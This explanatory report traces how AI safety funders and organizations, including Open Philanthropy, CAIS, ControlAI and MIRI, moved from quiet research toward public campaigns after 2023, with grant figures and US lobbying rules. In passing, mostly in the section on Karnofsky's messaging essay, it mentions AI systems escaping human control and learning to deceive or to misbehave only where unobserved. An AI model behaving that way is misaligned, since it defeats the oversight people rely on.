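# How AI safety funders and organizations changed their approach to public communication after 2023

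## Funders, organizations and the case for quiet before 2023

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing harm. Part of the field deals with catastrophic risks, such as AI systems escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. A few philanthropic funders pay for much of the nonprofit work on those risks. Until 2023, most of them, and most of the organizations they supported, preferred research and private persuasion to public campaigns. This report calls that preference the "quiet norm". Nobody wrote it down as a rule, so it is hard to say how strong it was or when it ended.

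Public communication means explaining AI risk to people outside the field through media, video, books, events or advertising. A documentary about AI risk is an example. Advocacy means arguing for a policy and trying to persuade decision-makers to support it, directly or through the public, as with a petition for a licensing law. Direct advocacy, or lobbying, is advocacy that involves contact with legislators or their staff, such as a meeting with a senator's aide about a licensing bill.

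### Who pays

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017. By then, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had already named AI as one of the organization's major priorities for 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016). He explained the choice in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he called AI a larger "bet" than the organization's other causes.

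Open Philanthropy's staff investigated and recommended grants, and Good Ventures mostly paid for them. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* says money can also come from a public charity, donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which a donor recommends gifts) and an Action Fund with more freedom to support lobbying. Tuna chairs the two boards that govern the staff, and Moskovitz sits on both. Outside donors have become more important, contributing over $100 million in 2024 according to Coefficient Giving (2025), but for most of the period the views of one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz, limited what the biggest funder could do. This became clear when Good Ventures later narrowed what it would pay for.

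The other funders are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds with money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped found Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes small grants, roughly $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals and new projects. It started in 2017 inside the Centre for Effective Altruism, a hub of the movement to find where money and effort do the most good. Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money by recommending where they give. According to estimates from public information, Coefficient Giving directed about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, Longview $60 million, SFF $35 million and the LTFF $3 million.

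The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is unusual in that it both makes grants and runs its own campaigns, but its early money went to research. An early Open Philanthropy survey of the field recorded a $10 million gift from Elon Musk to FLI for regranting to researchers.

### What US tax law allows

Most of these organizations work in the United States, where the tax code puts nonprofits into numbered categories. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity from their taxable income, and in exchange the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. According to guidance from the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organization may lobby as its sole or primary activity. It may also do some election work, but Telios Law's *Speak Up* notes that it cannot receive tax-deductible charitable gifts.

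In tax law, lobbying includes appeals to the public ("grassroots lobbying") as well as contact with legislators, according to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a guide for Congress (Chung, 2024). An article that urges readers to react to a general policy position can count even if it names no bill. Under IRS guidance, charities may hold educational meetings and distribute educational material on public policy without this counting as lobbying. Nonpartisan research generally doesn't count either, nor does testimony that a legislature has officially requested.

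How much lobbying a charity may do depends on which test applies to it. Under the numerical option in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity may spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of its spending on its mission, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A group that spends $3 million a year could spend $300,000 on lobbying, of which only a quarter, $75,000, could go to grassroots appeals. A charity that exceeds its limit in one year pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that exceeds it persistently and by a wide margin can lose its exempt status. Charities that do not choose this test face a vaguer rule, that lobbying must be "no substantial part" of what they do. Courts have accepted shares of between 5% and 20% of spending, Chung notes, though the percentage alone does not settle a case.

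A group that wants both deductible gifts and freedom to lobby can set up two organizations, a 501(c)(4) to lobby and a separate 501(c)(3) to collect deductible gifts for its other work. The Supreme Court pointed to this option for the group that had sued in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), when it upheld the limit on lobbying by charities.

Private foundations, which draw their money from few sources, face tighter rules than other charities. Good Ventures is a private foundation, according to the entry *Good Ventures Foundation* in Zeffy's directory of funders. According to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, a foundation that funds lobbying must pay a tax of 20% of the expenditure, and a further 100% if it fails to correct the expenditure in time. Foundations also cannot use the numerical allowance for lobbying.

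A large exception in the IRS's *General support grants to public charities* lets a foundation give unrestricted money to a charity that lobbies, as long as the foundation has not earmarked the grant for lobbying. The charity can even spend the money on lobbying. A grant to a 501(c)(4) brings more paperwork, because the foundation must take what the IRS calls "expenditure responsibility" for the money.

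These rules explain part of the reluctance to fund lobbying, but very little of the reluctance to fund public communication, since a foundation could have paid for educational books and films about AI risk at any time.

### Reasons for staying quiet

People who prefer to keep quiet seldom publish essays explaining why, so much of the written record of their reasons comes from critics who described those reasons in order to respond to them. Some of these critics wrote after the norm of keeping quiet had begun to break down.

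One fear was that publicity would speed up the technology. Daniel Dewey, in *Potential risks from advanced AI*, used the term "strategic risks" for dangers that arise from how powerful actors react to the prospect of advanced AI. If AI will determine who has influence in the world, it is also an opportunity to gain influence. On this view, a warning could backfire if a government heard that AI may become overwhelmingly powerful and concluded that it had better build it first. People also disagreed about whether faster progress would be bad overall. *Differential technological development*, an early investigation of the question, weighed the worry that safety work would not be ready in time against the hope that advanced AI could help with other catastrophic risks.

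Another fear was that the issue would become partisan, and climate change was the usual example. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay that urges the field to get better at public engagement, points out that half of the public grew more skeptical of human-caused climate change while the evidence for it was converging. A similar split over AI would have threatened any plan that depended on quiet work with officials of both parties.

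Credibility was another concern. If people warned of catastrophe and ten uneventful years followed, officials might stop listening. A common reply was that AI would do enough impressive things in those years to keep the warnings from looking foolish. Some also worried that leaders of AI companies might react badly to calls for slower progress, which would harm their relations with those companies. Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that this last worry, "we might get punished", is a practical concern, but that people had been treating it as though speaking up were a betrayal.

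Public campaigning also risked locking in bad policy. If a campaign led to a law that turned out to be a mistake, its supporters might not be able to undo it. People who did not yet know which rules would help therefore had reason to wait.

Finally, many people seem to have thought that outreach would fail. *The social alignment problem* describes an "assumption of hopelessness" about persuading the public, which people had adopted before anyone had tried very hard. This conflicts somewhat with the first reason, the fear of starting an arms race, because a message that nobody listens to is unlikely to start one.

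Some people dissented from the norm before 2023. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, called not building dangerous machines a "basic and obvious thing worthy of at least consideration". *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a forum discussion from after the public took notice, quotes a researcher who moved much of their time from technical work to outreach during 2022 after noticing that well-connected people were growing anxious about AI. But the discussion began with a complaint that almost nobody had prepared. One participant could find no plans for persuading the wider public and doubted that there had been any widely known discussion of the need for them.

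### Sign uncertainty

*Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Open Philanthropy published while Joe Biden was President-elect, makes the most careful case for caution. It opens with a success story that began in 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force that produced a report on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons. The president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for the report's authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who then introduced the bill that paid for dismantling thousands of warheads. Open Philanthropy told the story only to show how much good technology governance can do, but it also shows the quiet approach at its best, because an expert report led to a private briefing and then to legislation without needing a public campaign.

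On this account, nobody knew what an AI bill should contain. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might increase that risk by giving the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy called this "sign uncertainty", meaning that a funder doesn't know whether reaching its goal would help or harm, in addition to any doubt about whether it can reach the goal.

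A small invented example shows what this does to a funder's choices. Suppose $1 million can pay for either of these:

| | Chance of no effect | Chance of benefit | Chance of harm | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research program | 70% | 30%, worth 50 units | none | 0.3 × 50 = 15 units |
| Campaign for an AI law | 50% | 30%, worth 100 units | 20%, costing 100 units | (0.3 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 10 units |

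The campaign could do twice as much good as the research and is more likely to help than to harm, but its expected benefit is still lower. Open Philanthropy gives a similar example in a footnote, where adding a one-in-five chance of serious harm halves a grant's expected benefit. A funder that requires a certain benefit per dollar can therefore reject a project that it expects to do good on balance.

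Research may also show whether a law would do good or harm. If the funder could learn this from a study in advance, it would campaign only for a law that would do good, and the expected value of campaigning would rise from 10 units to 30. The study would be worth up to 20 units, minus its cost.

This argument assumes that little is lost by waiting. Suppose the study takes three years, and that by then a campaign could achieve only a quarter of what it could today. Learning first then yields 7.5 units, while acting at once yields 10. The example also gives silence a value of zero, which is reasonable only if nobody else is about to write the law. The argument was therefore much stronger in 2020, when few legislators were thinking about advanced AI, than it could be once they had started. It was also always stronger against campaigning for a particular policy than against explaining the problem.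 Objections to explaining the problem have to rest on the fears about speed, partisanship and credibility.

Open Philanthropy did not explicitly apply the idea to public campaigns, and its priorities included "research and advocacy" for goals it had come to believe in, such as better methods for checking that an AI system is safe. Its grants are better evidence of what the caution meant in practice. The post lists 37 from 2015 to 2020 that were at least partly for AI governance, and most went to universities, think tanks and individual scholars. The closest to exceptions were one grant to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigns in public, and four to FLI. Open Philanthropy roughly guessed that less than 35% of each FLI grant supported governance work of any kind.

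### Judging whether institutions changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached a mass audience within months. In March 2023, FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other people were by then discussing the risk publicly, and funders began to reconsider their own silence.

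Four things can show whether an institution then changed its behavior. Its stated position is the easiest to find and the easiest to change. Its spending is better evidence, though published grant lists leave out private grants, and a communications budget can grow tenfold and still be a tiny share of the total. Hiring is harder to reverse than a single grant, and a funder that hires people to find and judge communications projects expects to keep funding them. The fourth is the content of the communications it funds. The old caution could most easily survive there, because a funder can pay for many films explaining how AI might go wrong while declining to support any that ask for a halt.

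## 2023: the first grants and groups for public communication

### Which messages to spread

In January 2023, two months before FLI's open letter, Holden Karnofsky published an essay on his own blog encouraging people to talk about AI risk in public. He was then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, so the essay shows what a senior person at the largest funder thought the public should hear, though it was not the organization's policy.

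In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) argued that nearly anyone could help, if only by talking to friends, because so few people understood the important ideas that a little more awareness might snowball. But he wanted audiences to come away able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument. He thought a slogan such as "AI development should be illegal!" might well backfire, if only because people would find it annoying and hold that against the ideas behind it.

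Karnofsky's main worry was an old one, that warning people about AI could start a race to build it. He gave the example of trying to convince a friend that (a) AI could become very powerful within our lifetimes and (b) building it carelessly could be dangerous. The friend won't care about (b) without first believing some version of (a), so the conversation starts there. But (a) is also easier to understand, so the friend accepts it, misses (b), and tries to make sure that the right country builds powerful AI first. Karnofsky called this way of thinking the "competition frame", in contrast to the "caution frame", in which a rush to build AI could leave everyone worse off. He said he had seen people respond this way in several significant cases, which he felt unable to describe, and he was especially worried about national security officials.

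A hypothetical example shows why he cared so much about detail. Suppose 100 people hear a talk and 50 come to believe that AI will be powerful, but only 15 of those 50 also understand the danger. The talk has then produced 35 people who want to race and 15 who want to slow down. It does good overall only if each of the 15 has more than 2.3 times as much influence as each of the 35. If a better talk gets the danger across to 30 of the 50, those who want to slow down outnumber those who want to race by 30 to 20.

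For this reason, Karnofsky had doubts about spreading only the message that powerful AI matters and may come soon. He had similar doubts about messages that call AI dangerous without explaining how, or that focus on the risks that are easiest to understand. "Dangerous" suggests "powerful", so these messages could also encourage a race. People who understood the danger poorly might relax too early, once the problems they had heard about seemed to go away.

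Karnofsky favored messages that gave listeners a reason to hesitate. One was that misaligned AI, meaning AI with dangerous goals that nobody intended, could turn on all humans, including the people who built it. Another was that AI systems might learn to deceive. He worried that better training would make alarming incidents rarer and lead the public to decide that researchers had solved the problem, when the systems had only learned to misbehave where nobody would notice. The essay, published on his blog Cold Takes, also recommended telling people that AI projects should have to demonstrate safety before they deploy powerful systems, and that safety research is valuable and interesting work. Karnofsky wrote that he would by default favor slowing everything down if that were possible, so his objection to the slogan about making AI illegal was mostly about how slogans affect listeners.

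He advised communicators to build a relationship with an audience over time rather than aim for "viral blasts", unless they were unusually good at those. He was even more cautious himself. When he promoted an earlier series of essays on AI, he accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them, because he thought hosts who came to him would treat the subject with more care.

Karnofsky considered but rejected the idea that all efforts to raise awareness had done more harm than good, because he thought there would be almost no community working on the major risks without them. But his standard is hard to meet in a newspaper headline or a short video, where most people were hearing about AI. His argument also works best when listeners don't yet know that AI is powerful. After ChatGPT, companies and newspapers were constantly telling people this, so a short warning could do little further harm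 by revealing it. This objection is weaker against the worry about security officials, who might respond to a warning of danger by trying to get ahead of other countries even if they already knew AI was powerful.

Others in the field also began to address a wider audience. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's at Open Philanthropy, announced a new blog, Planned Obsolescence, on 27 March, according to *Public communication on AI safety*, the EA Forum's index of posts on the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was taking a much blunter message to podcasts and magazines.

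### The Center for AI Safety

The most widely noticed message of the year was the one-sentence May statement on extinction risk, organized by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. By the time YouGov's *Brands in the age of AI* described it, more than 350 executives, engineers and scientists had signed it, including top executives at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

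By Karnofsky's standard, the statement was risky to publish on its own. The signatories warned of danger without explaining how it would arise, and their comparison with nuclear war brought to mind a weapon that governments had raced to build. But the list of names answered two of the older objections to speaking up. Officials would find it hard to dismiss the warning as the view of a few eccentrics, and company leaders could hardly resent a statement they had signed. The signatories also didn't call for a particular law, so they avoided the danger of campaigning for a bad one.

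CAIS tried to explain the details in a weekly newsletter. EA Forum's *AI Safety Newsletter*, which lists the issues by date, puts the first on 10 April 2023. Early issues covered policy proposals, AI-generated persuasion, cybersecurity and the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Alignment Forum's *AI Safety Newsletter* describes it as written for a general audience with no technical background. The newsletter was closer than the statement to the sustained communication Karnofsky had recommended, though it presumably reached far fewer people.

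Public concern about AI rose in 2023. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a ten-point rise in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. The company had been asking about such threats for six years. YouGov found the rise unsurprising given the headlines about the statement. But the statement, ChatGPT's release and the rest of the year's news came close together, and a poll like this can't separate their effects.

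Open Philanthropy was paying for a good deal of CAIS's work. When it made an earlier grant of $5.16 million, it described that work as technical research and field-building. In April 2023 it recommended another $4,025,729 for general support, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* described the work as "research, field-building, and advocacy." The addition of "advocacy" is weak evidence of a change of policy, and may just mean that CAIS had begun to do more. Still, Open Philanthropy knew that advocacy was part of the work when it gave the money, and it put no visible restriction on how CAIS could spend it.

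In October, Open Philanthropy decided to stop funding the Center for AI Safety. Its *Center for AI Safety exit grant October 2023* records a final $1,866,559, enough for about a year of operations, and gives no reason for the exit. The evidence that this was punishment for the statement, which had come out five months earlier, is weak. Funders also leave when they expect other donors to step in or when they disagree with a grantee about something else, and Open Philanthropy later praised the statement in public.

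CAIS continued its public communication and later hired senior staff to lead it. John Sherman, a journalist, became director of public engagement and said, "It's time to get loud" (Center for AI Safety, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*). In June 2026, CAIS made Rochelle Nadhiri, a former executive at Robinhood and Meta, its head of public engagement. Her job was to turn safety research into narratives that would move people outside the technical community, according to Center for AI Safety (2026).

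### A press office for the field

Open Philanthropy's most explicit communications grant of 2023 was much smaller. The funder recommended $288,000 to the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that housed several projects, for the AI Safety Communications Centre (AISCC). According to Open Philanthropy, the centre was meant to give the AI safety community communications support and connect journalists with experts and resources. Open Philanthropy's page confirms the sum and purpose but shows no date. The date usually given, August 2023, comes from Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — AI Safety Communications Centre*, a third-party copy of the grant record.

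This was a cautious way to start. A centre that finds experts for journalists improves stories they have already decided to write. It doesn't have to choose a slogan or take a position on a law, and the public may never hear of it if it does its job well. This approach suited people who still had doubts about publicity but could see that it was coming anyway.

The centre was probably tiny. There is no public count of its staff, but a budget of $288,000 would pay for perhaps two or three people for a year. Alex Lintz, an AI governance researcher, co-founded it, according to his profile from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Shakeel Hashim, a former head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, represented the centre on a panel at a conference in early 2024. The panel, EA Global's *Media Professionals on Impactful GCR Communications*, also included journalists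 from Vox and *Asterisk* magazine, and discussed what coverage of catastrophic risks was getting right and wrong.

It is unclear what happened to the centre after that. Hashim moved into journalism. In the post that launched his newsletter, Transformer, he wrote that he "used to advise" many AI safety organizations on communications. By January 2025, when Filan (2025) interviewed him in *38.4* for a podcast on AI safety, he was grants director at Tarbell, a nonprofit that supports reporting on AI. The centre may have wound down or shrunk by then, but this is a guess based only on his career, and no closing announcement seems to exist. There is also no public assessment of whether the centre improved press coverage, which makes it hard for others to learn from the grant.

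Tarbell was still minor in 2023. Its backers that year included the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*.

### Polls and campaigns

Several new groups were more interested in changing policy than in helping journalists. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in 2023 to lobby in Washington. The AI Policy Institute, also founded that year, polled Americans about AI and used the results to argue for regulation.

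ControlAI, also founded in 2023, did similar work in Britain. Its stated mission is to prevent the development of unsafe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A later job advertisement, ControlAI's *Director of Communications*, describes a group that combines most of the methods the field had avoided. It seeks press coverage, makes videos, runs digital and physical campaigns, organizes events, drafts legislation and tries to influence policymakers. ControlAI says that in less than two years it had made several viral videos and drafted bills for both Britain and the United States.

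ControlAI paid for a YouGov poll of British voters on 18 and 19 October 2023 and released the results a week later, just before the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. According to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023), 86% supported a ban on deepfakes, 78% supported a global watchdog for AI, and 60% thought public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging.

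These numbers bear on two of the earlier reasons for avoiding public outreach. If 60% of voters already agreed with one of the most radical positions in the debate, it was hard to argue that nobody would listen. ControlAI also reported that opinion did not split along party lines, which offers some reassurance to people worried that AI would become a partisan issue like climate change.

But a group with a position had chosen the questions, and it is easy to agree that a frightening technology needs rules. Agreement in a survey doesn't show that people will base their vote on the issue or keep their view once a party they like takes the other side. The poll also came before any long public fight over AI, so it could not show whether one would make the issue partisan. British opinion is also a poor guide to opinion in the United States, where most of the leading companies are.

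### What Open Philanthropy paid for and took credit for

In Open Philanthropy's review of 2023, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, listed developments in which its funding had played a part, "sometimes modest". On AI, he wrote that its early commitment had helped to increase awareness of the risks. His first example was the CAIS statement, which he said had "made headlines across the globe". He listed it before the British summit and a US executive order on AI. This is good evidence that attitudes had changed, because a funder that still thought publicity was dangerous would be very unlikely to claim credit for it. It is weaker evidence about future spending, since Open Philanthropy had already made CAIS its exit grant.

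Funding changed much less. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* and *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* record two grants on the research side that are useful for comparison. The second went to the research group GovAI.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS | February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and competition prizes |
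| CAIS | April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| GovAI | May 2023 | $3,000,000 (as updated in 2024) | General support |
| AISCC | August 2023 | $288,000 | Communications support and contact with journalists |
| CAIS | October 2023 | $1,866,559 | General support (exit grant) |

The philosophers' grant alone was five times as large as the communications centre's. The centre's $288,000 was 2.7% of the $10.6 million total for the five grants in the table. Open Philanthropy made other AI safety grants in 2023, so the centre's share of its AI safety giving was lower still. The centre received about 0.04% of the more than $750 million that Open Philanthropy gave away that year across all causes, including malaria vaccines and housing reform.

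This undercounts communication, because CAIS could spend its general support on the newsletter and the statement. Including all of its two general grants would bring the total to about $6.2 million, which is too high because CAIS was also running a research program. The real figure is between $288,000 and $6.2 million, probably well towards the lower end. The grant descriptions don't allow a more precise estimate.

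Open Philanthropy was already willing to pay for mass media. Longterm Wiki lists $1.7 million in May 2023 for videos by Kurzgesagt, a popular animated science channel, after grants of $2.6 million in December 2021 and $3 million in March 2022. The record does not give the subjects of the videos, so these grants can't be counted as spending on AI risk. But they suggest that the small size of the AISCC grant had little to do with a general reluctance to reach large audiences.

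## 2024 onward: MIRI moves from research to public communication

While Open Philanthropy was trying out a small press office, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity in Berkeley, California, was giving up most of what it had done for twenty years. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. According to MIRI's own history, he soon realized that getting such an AI to share human values would be a problem in itself. This problem, now called alignment, became the institute's main research subject. MIRI was never large. In 2024, a forum user called Roko counted 11 people on its payroll at the end of 2022 and about $20 million in assets.

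### Why MIRI gave up on its own research

From 2013, MIRI's researchers worked on the mathematical foundations of alignment. In 2017 they added more practical engineering work because MIRI's leaders had begun to think powerful AI might arrive fairly soon. By 2020 the leaders doubted that MIRI's research, or anyone else's, would succeed in time. They scaled the work back, and in 2021 and 2022 they published essays and dialogues about how bad the situation looked.

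MIRI's decision to create a communications team depended on the public's reaction in 2023 as well as on its own pessimism. That March, Yudkowsky called in TIME for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. He then gave a TED talk. Stewart, who joined MIRI's communications staff the next year, reports that the TIME article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. In December, Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues invited Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, to a bipartisan forum on "doomsday scenarios", which Schumer opened by asking the sixteen guests how likely they thought such a scenario was.

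MIRI's leaders concluded that governments were somewhat more likely to stop AI development than researchers were to make it safe, though they thought both were unlikely. In early 2024, they announced that they would prioritize public communication and policy while continuing some technical research. By June, MIRI was ending its in-house support for Agent Foundations, the mathematical program it had started in 2013 (MIRI, 2024).

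MIRI was comparing two small probabilities, and it knew much more about one than the other. Its long record gave it reason to be pessimistic about alignment, or at least about its own approach. A researcher who commented on MIRI's announcement thought MIRI was too attached to its own framing of the problem and had wrongly inferred that further work was doomed. He suspected that philosophical work could still bring fast and unexpected progress, especially if more people approached the problem from unrelated starting points. At least one person at MIRI also disagreed with the overall choice and thought research would remain the institute's real advantage beyond the next year or so. The evidence that governments might act consisted of a popular magazine article, some well-received interviews and a Senate forum.

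### What MIRI set out to say

In May 2024, MIRI's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, published its communications strategy. The strategy's only objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, worldwide. MIRI thought that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragedy, but that nobody should build it before knowing how to do so safely. In the meantime, it made the smaller request that governments and companies set up an "off-switch", meaning the legal and technical controls, mostly over advanced computing hardware, that they would need to halt dangerous projects if they later decided to.

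Duleba began her case for a blunt message with the way legislators build coalitions, by giving something up to gain something else. She expected this process to weaken any law meant to prevent extinction until it could no longer do so. She thought the only way to avoid this was for legislators to understand for themselves that misaligned AI would kill everyone, including their own children. A milder message might well lead to a milder law, but MIRI believed such a law would not prevent extinction.

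Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and to save up credibility. She replied that many other groups already did this, and that many of their employees agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She also thought that audiences were tired of political speech and knew when someone was manipulating them. She said the most important reason was probably that MIRI was asking for drastic action, which nobody would take without hearing the full case for it. She accepted that some people would discount MIRI or stop inviting it to meetings.

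One group can reasonably be blunt while others are careful, as long as officials can tell them apart. If a senator's aide hears MIRI and decides that every AI safety organization secretly wants a shutdown, MIRI's candor hurts the careful groups. Duleba's remark about what those groups' employees say in private would make it harder for them to deny that they want one. But Karnofsky's worry about starting a race applies less to MIRI's message, because a listener who believes that AI will kill its builders has little reason to join a race to build it.

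MIRI aimed its strategy mainly at policymakers and their staff. Many of them can't judge technical claims themselves, so MIRI also wanted to reach the people they turn to for advice, particularly those with national security experience. It did not expect to convince a large majority of recognized AI experts and did not think it had to. It wanted to reach the general public because elected officials care what their constituents want. It also planned to keep talking to very technical people, who were its most committed supporters and best able to catch its mistakes.

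Duleba divided the material into "rock" and "wave" content. Rock content, such as a book or a website, stays useful for years. Wave content, such as a television interview or a social media post, responds to the news and is soon out of date. She imagined someone hearing about MIRI on a talk show, looking it up, reading its website or a book, and then following it on social media, where regular posts would keep the subject in mind. An interview would do little good if the viewer then found nothing worth reading, so MIRI decided to build the rock content first. It was considering a new website, a short book for general readers and an online reference for the complications that the book would leave out.

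The team would not invest in protests or grassroots campaigns, which it thought other groups were better at, although some employees attended protests as individuals. It also would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. It hoped to find another spokesperson rather than try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because demands on his time and energy were already holding MIRI back.

### A quiet first year

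At the start of 2024 the communications team consisted of Duleba and Rob Bensinger, who had done most of this work by himself since 2014. Mitchell Howe, one of three people the team hired between February and April, describes that year in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*. The team planned to launch the new website in 2024 but missed the date, partly because of trouble with web developers and changes of strategy, but mostly because the text was hard to write. They were trying to explain technical ideas with upsetting implications to people who knew much less about AI than MIRI's usual readers, without losing the precision those readers expected.

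Everyone at MIRI agreed that the world needed a halt, but they disagreed about their audience. The senior staff had spent years arguing with clever, technically minded people and knew the many ways such people misread the argument. The new writers had taught difficult subjects to more ordinary audiences. Each side doubted that the other's drafts would work, and by spring Duleba had concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to publishing. The team ran some quick message tests, and she held long conversations with people who knew varying amounts about AI. In *Communications in Hard Mode*, Howe describes a related debate about whether to show emotion. Intellectual readers tend to think that nobody with feelings about a subject can be impartial, but Howe suspected that MIRI would not get a worldwide response without some human connection.

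Demand for interviews also fell a little from its 2023 level, when MIRI could not supply enough spokespeople. At the end of the year Duleba stepped back from managing the team to work with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien, who already worked at MIRI, took over some of her duties. Some staff were disappointed by how little they had published. When MIRI posted its end-of-year update, a reader complained that it contained "barely any details" of what the institute had done and asked why donors should choose MIRI over other groups. A member of the communications team agreed that the post lacked detail, explained that much of the year had gone into hiring and "revving up", and said it was reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made a proper appeal.

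MIRI's status as a 501(c)(3) charity also restricted its work in Washington, according to an employee who answered Roko's question. If MIRI uses the IRS's numerical test, and if all of the $5.6 million it expected to spend in 2024 counted as spending on its mission, it could have spent about $430,000 on lobbying, or under 8% of its budget. Up to $107,500 of that could go to grassroots appeals. Educational material doesn't count towards the limit, so the tax rules cannot explain why the first year was so quiet.

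### The budget

MIRI's change of direction barely changed its size. The 2025 fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025) and the earlier update give these figures:

| Year | Spending |
|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | Between $5.4 million (2022) and $7.7 million (2020) |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million |
| 2026 | $8 million (median projection), with more than $10 million possible |

Even in 2025, the year of its largest publicity effort, MIRI spent less than it had in 2020, when its research team was at its largest. But MIRI now divides its budget differently, and for 2026 it projects spending $3.2 million on outreach, $2.3 million on research and $2.6 million on operations. Most of the research is now on governance, such as how countries could check that nobody is breaking an agreement to halt. MIRI says it still supports a small amount of in-house alignment research.

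MIRI's governance team started in 2024 and does the detailed work behind the public message. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four possible futures. In the first, governments regulate AI about as lightly as they do today. In the second, a single country takes control of AI development worldwide. In the third, rival countries hold each other back through sabotage and deterrence. The team judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all three and accepted only the fourth, in which countries build an off-switch and agree to halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues then drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe AI.

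### The book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die, and they say this is not hyperbole. Nearly all of the communications team's work that year went into the book's launch and online supplement.

The book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI's appeal gives no sales figures, and the ranking is imperfect evidence of wide public interest, because MIRI (2026) later told its supporters that the book might not have made the list without their help. Some reviewers called it a must-read, while others dismissed it. Interviews with the authors drew millions of views. The book was endorsed by people as different as the economist Ben Bernanke, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, a retired three-star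 general, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon.

MIRI did not expect to make money from the book, and by December 2025 producing and promoting it had cost far more than it had brought in. MIRI said it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence. It also said that several members of Congress, whom it did not name, had told its staff that the book had influenced their thinking, though no law had followed.

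### Who paid

In December 2025, MIRI ran its first fundraiser since 2019, asking for $6 million and raising $3.4 million. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 had funded it through its change of strategy, and it had not known whether donors who supported its mathematical research would also support public communication. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors took part. More than half were new, but returning donors gave 62% of the money. Donors gave about $515,000 before Christmas Day and more than that on 31 December alone.

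Two much larger gifts arrived early in 2026. With the fundraiser, they brought the total to $16.3 million:

| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10 million | 61% |
| An anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| Individual donors to the fundraiser | $1.8 million | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (matching grant) | $1.6 million | 10% |

MIRI said it had roughly tripled its reserves. It had expected to end 2025 with $10 million if it raised nothing more, so the gifts would bring its reserves to about $26 million, enough for a little over three years of spending at the 2026 rate.

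Moskovitz's gift meant that one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving was now paying for the field's bluntest public message. But it doesn't show that the grantmakers who work for him had come to like MIRI's way of arguing, because MIRI thanks Moskovitz himself and mentions neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving.

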